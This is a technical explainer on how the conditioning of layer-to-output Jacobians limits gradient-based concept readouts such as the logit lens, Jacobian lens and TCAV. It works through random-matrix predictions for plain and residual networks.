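# How Jacobian conditioning across depth limits gradient-based readouts of concepts in neural networks

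## What is a gradient-based concept readout, and what can make it unreliable?

A gradient-based concept readout uses gradients to identify which concept a neural network's internal state carries. A language model converts text into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its next word from them layer by layer. People can't read these lists directly, but a researcher can measure how the output would change if the numbers changed slightly. If a small push in some direction makes the word "spider" more likely, that direction is related to spiders, at least in its effect on the output. The gradient, which is the set of derivatives of an output score with respect to every number in the activation, gives the effect of all small pushes at once, and computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

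Researchers were using gradients to explain image classifiers by 2014. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to large language models with the Jacobian lens, which turns any activation into a ranked list of words.

Gradient methods have a mixed record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of the problem to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline against which a method measures each contribution. The network itself is another cause. A gradient reaches an early activation only by passing back through every later layer, and each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. After a few dozen layers, the difference between two distinct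 activations may have almost no effect on the result. In numerical analysis, *conditioning* describes how uneven this stretching is.

### The residual stream and its Jacobians

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps one vector, usually of several thousand numbers: the residual stream. The vector starts out as a code for the token itself. Each block of the network then computes an update from it and adds the update on:

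h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the value at layer l, and f_l is the block's computation, which consists of an attention step that moves information between token positions and a small feedforward network that works within one position. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard length, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of each row with the vector is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

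Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to h_l. The next layer then changes by B_l δ, where B_l is the block Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h_(l+1) with respect to h_l. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write it as B_l = I + ∂f_l/∂h_l. The identity matrix I is there because the block adds its update to an untouched copy of its input. The following block multiplies the change by its own Jacobian, and so on to the top. For a network with L blocks, numbered from 0, the final residual stream changes by J_l(x) δ, where

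J_l(x) = B_(L-1) ⋯ B_(l+1) B_l

This product is the layer-to-output Jacobian for the input x. Every factor depends on x because f_l is nonlinear. Multiplying out n such factors gives 2^n terms, one for each choice of which blocks to go through and which to skip. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes the gradient as a sum over paths, each contributing the product of the weights and slopes along it.

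Attention complicates the calculation because a change at one token position also affects later positions. The exact calculation stacks all positions into one long vector, multiplies the larger block Jacobians, and picks out the part that links a source position t to a target position t'. Fernando and Guitchounts reduce the computation by passing each token through the blocks on its own, so their Jacobian products leave out every path that runs through another position.

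Uneven stretching compounds with depth. If every block lengthens vectors along one direction by 10 percent and shortens vectors along another by 10 percent, then after 40 blocks the first are 45 times their original length and the second are 1.5 percent of theirs, a ratio of about 3,000. This example assumes that the directions successive blocks stretch most line up. If they do not, some of the stretching cancels, so the singular values of the individual blocks do not determine those of their product.

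### Singular values, condition number and effective rank

Any matrix J has a singular value decomposition, J = U Σ Vᵀ. J maps a set of perpendicular input directions v_1, v_2, … to perpendicular output directions u_1, u_2, … and multiplies lengths along them by the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. An input change along a direction with singular value 10 becomes ten times as long at the output, and one along a direction with singular value 0.1 becomes a tenth as long.

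The condition number is the ratio of the extremes:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

The condition number κ of a matrix equals 1 when the matrix scales every vector by the same factor, which also means it preserves angles. If any singular value is zero, κ is infinite.

Because it looks at only two singular values, the condition number can mislead. The effective rank uses all of them. Let p_i be the share of direction i in the total squared stretching, p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j². Then

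effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

This is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares, a formula that *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) credits to Roy and Vetterli. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. Fernando and Guitchounts also use the participation ratio, (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴, which also equals k in that case and otherwise gives less weight to the long tail of small values.

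One matrix can have a higher condition number than another and still have a higher effective rank. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, if 4,095 singular values equal 1 and the last equals one millionth, the condition number is a million, but the effective rank is 4,095 and a readout would lose almost nothing. If one singular value equals 100 and the rest equal 1, the condition number is only 100. But a single direction then carries 71 percent of the squared stretching, so the effective rank drops to about 20 and the matrix is much worse for readouts than the first.

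### Four readouts

Gradient readouts all use the transposed Jacobian to map an output direction back to layer l. For a token q with unembedding row w_q, the gradient of the token's score with respect to h_l is J_l(x)ᵀ w_q, ignoring the final normalization.

Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's value. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how this product differs from the gradient alone with a toy forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which means the forecast is far more sensitive to an extra dollar in x_2 than in x_1. The product measures how much each investment contributes to the total. If someone invests 100 dollars in x_1 and 1 dollar in x_2, 105 dollars of the total come from x_1 and 10 from x_2. Applying the method to an activation h_l and summing the products over its coordinates gives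 token q the score w_qᵀ J_l(x) h_l.

To compute a directional derivative along a concept vector, the researcher first chooses a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random examples. They train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets and take the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, called the concept activation vector. The dot product of v with the gradient of the "zebra" score measures how fast that score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive, so it does not depend on the derivative's size.

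The logit lens uses no gradient, but it is the natural point of comparison. It treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

This assumes that all later blocks add nothing. It takes little compute and is often accurate enough near the output. The assumption fails where a model represents the same feature in different directions at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

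The Jacobian lens inserts a matrix to correct for the later blocks. In the form that Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give,

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

where J_l, now without the x, is the averaged Jacobian: the mean of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t over prompts, over source positions t and over the same or later positions t'. Averaging is needed because the derivative for one prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in that prompt. Setting J_l to the identity gives back the logit lens.

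Under the Jacobian lens, each token has its own direction at each layer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the method to another architecture, gives the direction as J_lᵀ times the token's unembedding row, with the fixed weights of the final normalization folded in where the model has them. A token's score is the dot product of this direction with the activation, up to a rescaling common to all tokens. The lens therefore resembles gradient times input, but it uses an average gradient instead of the gradient for the current prompt. The average leaves out the derivative of the final normalization. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that this derivative depends on the context, so averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits.

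*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives weak continuations such as "been" and "not"; "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34. The Jacobian lens ranks "Spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, then shifts to "legs" and "claws". The test uses only one prompt, and the author knew what to look for.

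### Stability, resolution and faithfulness

A list of plausible words is easy to over-trust, and there are at least three separate ways in which it can be bad.

Stability is how little a readout changes when the input, the context or the sample used to fit it changes slightly. To measure it, one can fit the Jacobian lens on two different sets of prompts and compare the resulting word lists, or reword a prompt without changing its meaning and check whether "spider" still ranks first.

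Resolution is how well a readout distinguishes concepts. The angle between two tokens' directions is a simple measure of it. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" are almost parallel, nearly every activation that scores high on one will score high on the other, and only a small difference in scores will determine which ranks higher.

Faithfulness is how well a readout predicts the effect of changing the activation. The test is to add δ to the activation, run the model, and compare the actual change in the scores with the predicted one. The term needs a fixed definition because Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks disagree about which method is the most "faithful". The two changes are guaranteed to match only in the limit of small δ. Yan and colleagues add that the linear prediction is usable over a smaller range where the function curves strongly. The Jacobian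 lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation, which is not a small change.

A readout can do well on one of these standards and fail on another. For example, a readout that printed the same ten words for every activation would be perfectly stable but have no resolution. A badly conditioned Jacobian makes a readout behave somewhat like this.

### A two-dimensional example

Shrink the residual stream to two numbers and let the layer-to-output Jacobian be

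J = diag(10, 0.1)

A Jacobian that stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth of its size has condition number κ = 100 and effective rank 1.001. Suppose two concepts have output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts are as easy as possible to tell apart at the output.

Pulled back through J, the directions become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). The angle between them is about 1.1 degrees.

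Judged by the output directions alone, the activation (1, 1) carries the first concept and none of the second. With the Jacobian, its scores are 10.1 and 9.9, which a softmax over just these two tokens would turn into 55 and 45 percent. The logit lens, which omits the Jacobian, would give scores of 2 and 0, or 88 and 12 percent. A final normalization scales the long vector J h = (10, 0.1) back to standard length, which cuts the gap between the scores from 0.2 to 0.03. The first concept still scores higher, but a small error anywhere could reverse the order.

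The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write each token's lens direction as a sum over the singular directions of the averaged Jacobian:

j_q = Σ_i σ_i ⟨u_i, w_q⟩ v_i

Each v_i in a token's direction is weighted by the singular value σ_i and by the overlap between the token's unembedding row and the output direction u_i. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the directions for tens of thousands of tokens are all made up almost entirely of the same few v_i. Directions confined to so few dimensions tend to overlap more. Two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, which is nearly a right angle, but about 0.32 in 10 dimensions.

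The effect also depends on how the concepts overlap with the Jacobian's strong and weak axes. If the two concepts in the example had pointed along (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would have pulled back to (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are still perpendicular but differ in length by a factor of 100. The concept on the weak axis would then need an activation 100 times as large to reach the same score, so it would rarely appear in a ranked list.

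When σ_i = 0, the difference disappears completely. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument about steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to change a model's behaviour. If J v_0 = 0, then J(v + v_0) = J v, so to first order v and v + v_0 cannot be distinguished from the output. They also tested this on two models with five traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector barely changed how strongly the generated text showed the trait, with an average effect size of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This result is consistent with the argument but only weakly supports it, because a random unit vector in a space of thousands of dimensions may be too small a change to matter.

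The crowded readout in the example is perfectly faithful. If the rest of the network is the linear map J, the two concepts do end up with nearly the same score, and the readout predicts every intervention exactly. Crowding therefore doesn't interfere with predicting the model's next output, but it can hide what the activation contains, because a difference can be large at layer l and still have little effect on this output. The same difference may have a large effect in another context, where the Jacobian is different.

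### Multiplying by J and inverting it

In numerical analysis, a large condition number is a problem because solving equations can then amplify small errors. Suppose someone observes y = J h and wants to recover h. In the example, h = (1, 1) gives y = (10, 0.1). If the measurement of the second coordinate is too high by 0.1, which is 1 percent of the length of y, solving for h gives (1, 2), an error of 71 percent. The error grows because solving for h divides it by the small singular value, 0.1, which turns an error of 0.1 into an error of 1.

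A readout starts from h, which the researcher knows to machine precision, and multiplies it by J, which is the reverse of solving a system of equations. An error of 1 percent in h = (1, 1) produces an error of at most 1.4 percent in J h, because the matrix enlarges the signal about as much as the error. A large condition number is therefore much less of a concern for a readout than for a system of equations. For example, κ = 10⁶ does not mean that a readout magnifies noise a millionfold.

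The one exception is when the signal lies along a weak direction and the error along a strong one, because the matrix then shrinks the signal and enlarges the error. For example, if h = (0, 1) and the first coordinate has an error of 0.01, the output should be (0, 0.1) but is (0.1, 0.1). The relative error has grown from 1 percent to 100 percent, which is the full factor κ.

The TCAV score is vulnerable to this because it counts only the signs of the directional derivatives. Suppose the concept vector is (0, 1) and the output direction is (1, −1). The directional derivative is then −0.1, so the concept lowers the output. If the classifier that produced the concept vector is off by one degree towards the first axis, the derivative becomes +0.07, and the TCAV score for inputs that share this Jacobian jumps from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by retraining the classifier,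 typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keeping only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. This would catch a tilt that varies between runs, but not one that comes from the concept photographs themselves, for example if the striped objects in them also tend to share a colour.

Errors in the matrix cause similar problems, and the Jacobian lens always uses an estimated matrix. For the activation (2, −1), the correct scores are 19.9 for the first concept and 20.1 for the second. If the zero in the lower left corner of J is replaced with 0.1, an error of 1 percent of the largest singular value, the scores become 20.1 and 19.9, so the first concept incorrectly scores higher.

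Some uses of the Jacobian lens do involve an inversion. To swap one concept for another inside a model, Gurnee and colleagues express the activation in terms of two tokens' lens directions, exchange the two coefficients and put the result back. *J-Space* reports that exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Finding the coefficients takes a pseudoinverse because the directions are not perpendicular, and when the directions are crowded together, a small change in the activation can change the coefficients a lot. For example, with the directions (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), the activation (1, 0) has the coefficients 0.05 and 0.05. Moving the activation by 1 percent, to (1, 0.01), changes them to 0.1 and 0.

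## What does random-matrix theory predict without skip connections?

So far the examples have used invented Jacobians. Random-matrix theory derives the singular values from a few facts about the network: its depth, its width, its nonlinearity and the distribution of its weights. The cleanest results are for networks with random weights and no skip connections, in which every layer replaces its input instead of adding to it:

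h_(l+1) = W_l φ(h_l) + b_l

Here φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, W_l is an N × N weight matrix, b_l is a vector of constants called biases, and N is the width. This plain network shows how depth affects a Jacobian without skip connections, and exact formulas describe the effect, though no current language model has this architecture.

Without skip connections, the block Jacobian is B_l = W_l D_l, where D_l is a diagonal matrix of the nonlinearity's slopes φ′ at the entries of h_l. D_l scales a small change in h_l by each unit's slope, and W_l then mixes the units. J is the product of L such factors. For a readout in the middle of a network, L is the number of layers after the readout.

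### Signal length and average stretch

Suppose every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and every bias from one with variance σ_b². Mean-field theory follows one number through the network, the average squared entry of h_l, written q_l. One number is enough because each entry of h_(l+1) is a sum of many independent random terms. In a wide layer the entries therefore follow a bell curve around zero, and q_l is its variance. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, give the rule that takes q from one layer to the next:

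q_(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q_l z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. The rule squares and averages the outputs of the nonlinearity, multiplies by the weight variance and adds the bias variance. Repeating it usually drives q to a fixed point q*, at which a layer returns the value it received. In networks with the S-shaped function tanh this often takes only about four layers, as Poole and colleagues found in theory and in simulations with 1,000 units per layer.

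Once q has settled, all layers are statistically alike, and one more number gives their average stretch:

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

The quantity χ is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change, and it equals the mean squared singular value of B_l. These factors multiply across layers, so the mean squared singular value of J is χ^L.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) found in *Deep Information Propagation* that gradients follow the same law, with their variance multiplied by χ at each layer going backwards. They assumed that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, cite rigorous proofs that support this assumption by showing that layer Jacobians behave as if independent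 in the limit of large width, for both of the weight distributions discussed below.

There are three cases:

- If χ < 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and gradients vanish. With χ = 0.9, 50 layers leave 0.5 percent of a change's squared length.
- If χ > 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and gradients explode. With χ = 1.1, 50 layers multiply the squared length by 117.
- If χ = 1, the network is critical, and the average squared length of a change stays the same at any depth.

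When gradients vanish equally in all directions, a readout that normalizes its result or only ranks concepts keeps its resolution, because the shared factor cancels. Interventions, however, lose their effect. The activation at layer l keeps its length because q stays at q*, but any small change to it fades in later layers, so a faithful readout would have to report that almost nothing done at layer l matters at the output. In the chaotic phase, the readout can become unstable, because small differences between inputs grow until the gradient at one input is a poor guide to the gradient at another.

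Trainable networks lie close to the critical case. Schoenholz and colleagues define a depth scale over which signals fade, equal to −1/log χ in the ordered phase. It is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and becomes infinite at χ = 1. On two standard image datasets, they could train plain networks only when the depth was not much larger than this scale.

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve symmetric about zero, its slope is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2 and criticality requires σ_w² = 2. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) confirms this value in networks of width 256. It also extends the stability results to sparse and to correlated weights, which is useful here because trained weights are unlikely to be independent.

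### Why χ = 1 is not enough

Criticality (χ = 1) fixes only the mean squared singular value of J. At width 4,096, the mean is 1 if all squared singular values equal 1, and J then preserves every angle. The mean is also 1 if one squared singular value equals 4,096 and the rest are zero, but J then maps everything onto a line, and every concept gets the same direction up to sign and length.

Telling such cases apart requires the whole distribution of singular values. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculated it with free probability, a branch of mathematics that treats large random matrices somewhat as ordinary probability treats random numbers. Its version of independence is called freeness. Roughly, two matrices are free if the directions one stretches most have no special relation to the directions the other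 stretches most.

Freeness helps because of a function called the S-transform. Let m_k be the average k-th power of the squared singular values of a matrix. Collect these averages in one function,

M(z) = m_1/z + m_2/z² + m_3/z³ + …

and let M⁻¹ be its inverse function. The S-transform is then

S(z) = (1 + z) / (z M⁻¹(z))

The S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. The calculation for 50 matrices therefore needs only two S-transforms, one for the slopes D and one for the weights W, whose product is raised to the 50th power.

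For ReLU the calculation is short. A fraction p = 1/2 of the slopes are 1 and the rest are 0, so every average m_k of the squared slopes equals p. The series sums to M(z) = p/(z − 1), which gives S = (1 + z)/(z + p). The Gaussian weights have S = 1/(σ_w²(1 + z)). The factors 1 + z cancel, and L layers together have

S(z) = 1 / (σ_w² (z + p))^L

At criticality σ_w² p = 1. Turning the S-transform back into M⁻¹ gives

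M⁻¹(z) = (1/z + 1) (1 + z/p)^L = 1/z + (1 + L/p) + …

In general this expansion starts with m_1/z + m_2/m_1, so one can read off the first two averages: m_1 = 1 and m_2 = 1 + L/p. The variance of the squared singular values is m_2 − m_1², hence

variance = L/p

The largest squared singular value comes from the same function. It is the lowest value that M⁻¹ takes for positive z, which lies near z = p/L when L is large. Inserting this z gives

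largest squared singular value ≈ eL/p

with e = 2.718. Both formulas also apply to hard tanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside, if p stands for the fraction of units in the sloping part. Pennington and colleagues checked the theory against simulated networks of width 1,000 and found excellent agreement.

At the critical point, where nothing vanishes or explodes on average, the spread still grows in proportion to depth. This is far slower than the exponential growth in the earlier example, where each block stretched by 10 percent and the strong directions of all blocks lined up. In a random network these directions don't line up, so much of the stretching cancels, but the remaining spread is still large.

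### Fifty ReLU layers

For a network of width 4,096 with Gaussian weights and 50 critical ReLU layers, the squared singular values of the Jacobian J have mean 1 and variance 50/0.5 = 100. The largest is about 272, so J lengthens vectors in its most amplified direction by a factor of about 16.5.

In terms of the averages m_1 and m_2, the participation ratio is N m_1²/m_2. For critical Gaussian ReLU layers this becomes

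participation ratio = N / (2L + 1)

With 50 layers it is 4,096/101, or about 41. Out of 4,096 directions, J in effect passes on 41.

The entropy-based effective rank, a different measure, is about 61 for the same spectrum. Both measures support the same main point, but a value of 41 in one study and 61 in another could describe the same network.

The participation ratio relates more directly to resolution. If we pull two unrelated, nearly perpendicular output directions back through J, the mean squared cosine between the results is about 1 divided by the participation ratio. The typical cosine is therefore 0.16 after 50 layers, ten times the value for random directions in the full space. The table gives the same calculation for readouts closer to the output.

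| Layers still to come | Variance of squared singular values | Largest squared singular value | Participation ratio | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1,365 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 54 | 195 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 50 | 136 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 100 | 272 | 41 | 0.16 |

In a plain random network, resolution gets steadily worse as the readout moves farther from the output, with no depth at which it suddenly fails.

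The effect of an error in an activation depends on the error's direction. J roughly preserves the length of a random vector, because the vector mixes directions that J stretches with directions that it shrinks. If an activation behaves like a random vector, a random error of 1 percent stays near 1 percent after J is applied, but an error of the same size along the direction J stretches most grows to about 16 percent of the result. Small changes in wording or context would therefore usually change a readout only slightly, but occasionally change it a lot.

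At the other end of the spectrum, many singular values are exactly zero. Each ReLU layer sets about half of the slopes to zero, so J has rank at most about 2,048 and an infinite condition number. This is already true after one layer, where a readout can still use 1,365 effective directions, so the condition number doesn't help compare depths.

The remaining directions are not much better preserved. For matrix products without ReLU slopes, Hanin and Jiang (2025) proved in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* that the squared singular values, raised to the power 1/L, spread evenly between 0 and 1 as the depth L and the width grow. The result holds however fast the depth grows relative to the width, and under mild conditions on the distribution of the matrix entries. For 50 layers, the median squared singular value is therefore near (1/2)^50, so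 half of all directions shrink to less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of their length. If two activations differ only along such directions, no gradient readout of this output will separate them in practice.

### Orthogonal weights and the shape of the nonlinearity

The spread has two sources, the weights and the slopes. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived a formula for the critical variance that covers any nonlinearity and separates the two:

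variance = L × (μ_2/μ_1² − 1 + g)

Here μ_1 is the mean of the squared slopes and μ_2 is the mean of the slopes' fourth powers, so μ_2/μ_1² − 1 measures how unequal the squared slopes are. The term g depends on the weights. It is 1 for Gaussian matrices and 0 for orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect vectors, up to a common scale factor. In a purely linear network with orthogonal weights, both terms are zero, and at criticality every singular value of J is exactly 1 at any depth, a condition called perfect dynamical isometry.

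This does not work with ReLU, because half of its slopes are 0 and half are 1 whatever the size of the signal, so the first term is always 1. Switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights helps, lowering the variance from 2L to L. For 50 layers, the switch raises the participation ratio from 41 to 80 and lowers the largest squared singular value from 272 to about 135. But the variance still grows with depth for every choice of σ_w and σ_b.

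S-shaped activation functions can keep the variance small because they are nearly linear around zero. Reducing σ_w and σ_b together along the critical line lowers q*, which increases the fraction p of units in the linear range. For hard tanh with orthogonal weights, the variance is L(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.98, which requires q* of about 0.18, a 50-layer network has a variance of about 1 and a participation ratio of about 2,030. The same adjustment does almost nothing for Gaussian weights, because their variance is L/p, which cannot fall below L.

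The drawback is that only 2 percent of the units in each layer act nonlinearly, so the network keeps concepts distinct largely because each layer computes very little.

For networks of this kind, the 2018 paper found that the spectrum settles into a fixed shape at infinite depth if q* shrinks with depth at the right rate. This rate depends on the nonlinearity and keeps the variance constant. Many nonlinearities share the same limiting shape. One class includes hard tanh and a ReLU whose kink lies away from zero, and another includes the smooth S-shaped function erf and a smoothed ReLU. With the variance held at 1/4, the limiting singular values in the smooth class all lie between 0.57 and 1.56. In the hard-tanh class, the main part of the spectrum runs from 0 to 0.82, with a spike at 1.13. Both classes have a participation ratio of 80 percent of N, and so the same average resolution, but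 the condition number is about 2.7 in the smooth class and infinite in the hard-tanh class.

Pennington and colleagues also proved that, for any nonlinearity with slope 1 at zero, only orthogonal weights allow such a limit. Any unevenness in the weight matrices accumulates with depth, and the nonlinearity cannot undo it.

All these calculations assume that q is at its fixed point in every layer. This assumption fails at the end of the critical line where the biases are zero. Combette and colleagues studied that point for a class of bounded activation functions that includes tanh and sine. They found that q approaches its fixed point of zero only as 1/l, too slowly for the difference to be ignored, and that the mean squared singular value of J falls as 1/L. This rules out strict isometry, even with orthogonal weights.

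The correction matters less for a readout, because a common factor of 1/L cancels in a ranking. The spread of the squared singular values relative to their mean matters more. Combette and colleagues found that this ratio, measured as standard deviation over mean, grows as √L with Gaussian weights and stays bounded with orthogonal ones. Orthogonal networks therefore keep their advantage in resolution.

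In 2017, Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training and found that initial isometry lasted for some time. It lasted best when the networks started with a small nonzero q*, rather than at q* = 0, where isometry is perfect.

### Finite width

Free probability takes the width to infinity before considering depth. In that limit, at criticality, almost every fixed direction keeps its length exactly, and exceptions such as the strongest singular directions are vanishingly rare. Real layers have finite width, so each layer adds a little randomness.

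When a ReLU layer at criticality receives a fixed vector of length 1, the squared length of its output is an average of N terms, one per unit. A term is zero if the unit is off and twice the square of a standard normal variable if it is on. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has variance 5/N. Each successive layer multiplies the squared length by another random factor of this kind. The logarithm of the final squared length is therefore a sum of many small random terms, which is approximately normal.

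Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem. For a fixed unit vector u and layers of equal width,

log ‖J u‖² is approximately normal with mean −β/2 and variance β = 5L/N

The squared length is thus roughly log-normal, with a spread that depends on the ratio of depth to width. The squared length still averages 1, but its typical value is lower because a few large values pull the average up. Taking width to infinity before depth makes the spread disappear, whereas taking depth to infinity first drives the logarithm of the squared length to minus infinity, so the vector shrinks to zero.

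For 50 layers of width 4,096, β is 0.06, and the length of a typical vector varies by about 12 percent. At width 256, β is 0.98. The squared length then has a median of only 0.61 and is often larger or smaller than that by a factor of nearly three.

This predicts that gradient readouts will favor some concepts over others. The random draw of the weights alone gives some tokens longer directions, and longer directions produce larger scores. Of the 5L/N spread, about 4L/N comes from the uneven singular values and differs between directions. The remaining L/N comes from the number of units that happen to be on, which affects all directions alike and so cancels in a ranking. The bias is mild in a wide network, but in a narrow, deep one it could determine which concept ranks first.

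Finite width also limits the depth at which the earlier formulas hold. In networks of width 256 with a sine nonlinearity, Combette and colleagues found that the predicted spectrum was accurate with Gaussian weights only until the depth was about equal to the width. With orthogonal weights, it remained accurate beyond that depth.

When depth is large compared with width, the Jacobian's singular values separate exponentially, because each of the leading ones grows or shrinks at a different constant rate per layer. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* for random weights combined with random on-off slopes, a close model of ReLU. By their formula, the top two rates differ by about 1/N in a network of width N whose slopes are on half the time. Through this effect alone, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest would take about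 4,000 layers to grow by a factor of 2.7 at width 4,096, and about 64 layers at width 64.

Training may make the singular values separate sooner. Haas and colleagues trained a 10-layer network of width 64, with fixed slopes, to reproduce a linear map of rank 10, and its leading singular values moved apart as it learned. They also proved that strong separation makes the leading singular directions of successive products align. Readouts from neighbouring layers would then agree closely because the same few directions dominate all of them, and this agreement could be mistaken for reliability.

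## How do skip connections and normalization change the prediction?

Skip connections add the identity matrix to each factor of the layer-to-output Jacobian, so each block Jacobian is I + F_l, where F_l is the Jacobian of the block's update (the residual branch). A block with small F_l barely changes what passes through it, but when F_l is large, the identity hardly matters and the block behaves like a plain layer. Most of the theory is therefore about how large the branches are and what keeps them small.

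### Branch size and growth

Suppose F_l is random with mean zero, independent of the other blocks, and multiplies the squared length of a vector by s² on average. For a unit vector u,

E‖(I + F_l)u‖² = 1 + 2E[u·F_l u] + E‖F_l u‖² = 1 + s²

The middle term vanishes because F_l has mean zero, which leaves a factor of 1 + s² per block. These factors multiply over L blocks, so the mean squared singular value of J is (1 + s²)^L.

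For 32 blocks with s² = 1, this product is about 4 billion, so J makes a typical vector about 65,000 times as long. With s² = 1/32, the product is about 2.7. Gradients can't vanish on average, since no factor is below 1, but they explode easily. Ling, He and Qiu (2018), in *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning*, conclude that the variance of the weights has to shrink in proportion to 1/L. The only other way to keep the product bounded is to push the slopes of the nonlinearity towards zero, which would switch off nearly all units.

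As in plain networks, resolution depends on the spread and not on the average growth. Ling and colleagues show that the relative variance of the squared singular values, meaning their variance divided by the square of their mean, adds up over blocks. Each block contributes

(2s² + v s⁴) / (1 + s²)²

Here v is the variance that a plain critical layer with the same weights and nonlinearity would contribute. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, v is 2. For large s², the contribution approaches v, as if there were no skip connection. For small s², the contribution is about 2s², regardless of v.

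With ReLU and Gaussian weights the expression simplifies to 2s²/(1 + s²), so with n blocks still to come,

participation ratio = N / (1 + 2ns²/(1 + s²))

At s² = 1, each block adds 1 to the relative variance and a plain layer adds 2, so skip connections around full-strength branches only halve the effective depth. At width 4,096, the Jacobian of 32 such blocks passes on about 124 directions, compared with 63 for 32 plain layers. With s² = 1/32, it passes on about 1,390, roughly as many as a single plain ReLU layer.

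### One parameter for the whole spectrum

For weak branches, v drops out, so the distribution of singular values has the same shape for every activation function and for both Gaussian and orthogonal weights. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues, 2019) derives the full distribution in this regime, which depends only on c, the sum of s² over all the blocks. In plain networks, by contrast, only orthogonal weights with a suitable nonlinearity limited the spread.

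The S-transform of the squared singular values becomes exp(−c(1 + 2z)), and the edges of the spectrum follow from it:

largest squared singular value = (1 + c + √(c(c + 2))) × exp(√(c(c + 2)))

The smallest squared singular value is the reciprocal of the largest, so the same expression also gives the condition number of J. At c = 1, the condition number is about 21 and all singular values lie between 0.22 and 4.6. At c = 0.125, they lie between 0.60 and 1.66. J loses no direction completely, whereas a plain ReLU network loses half of them in its first layer.

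The edges move apart quickly once c is large, and at c = 10 the condition number is about 1.3 million. The participation ratio in this limit is N/(1 + 2c), which is still 195 directions at width 4,096, so the condition number again makes the problem look worse than the participation ratio does.

Tarnowski and colleagues tested the formula on untrained networks, using small photographs from CIFAR-10 as input. They tuned the weights to give c = 0.125 for ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and several other activation functions, in networks of 10 and 20 blocks. The measured spectra coincided. The theory assumes infinite depth, but it was already accurate at 10 blocks.

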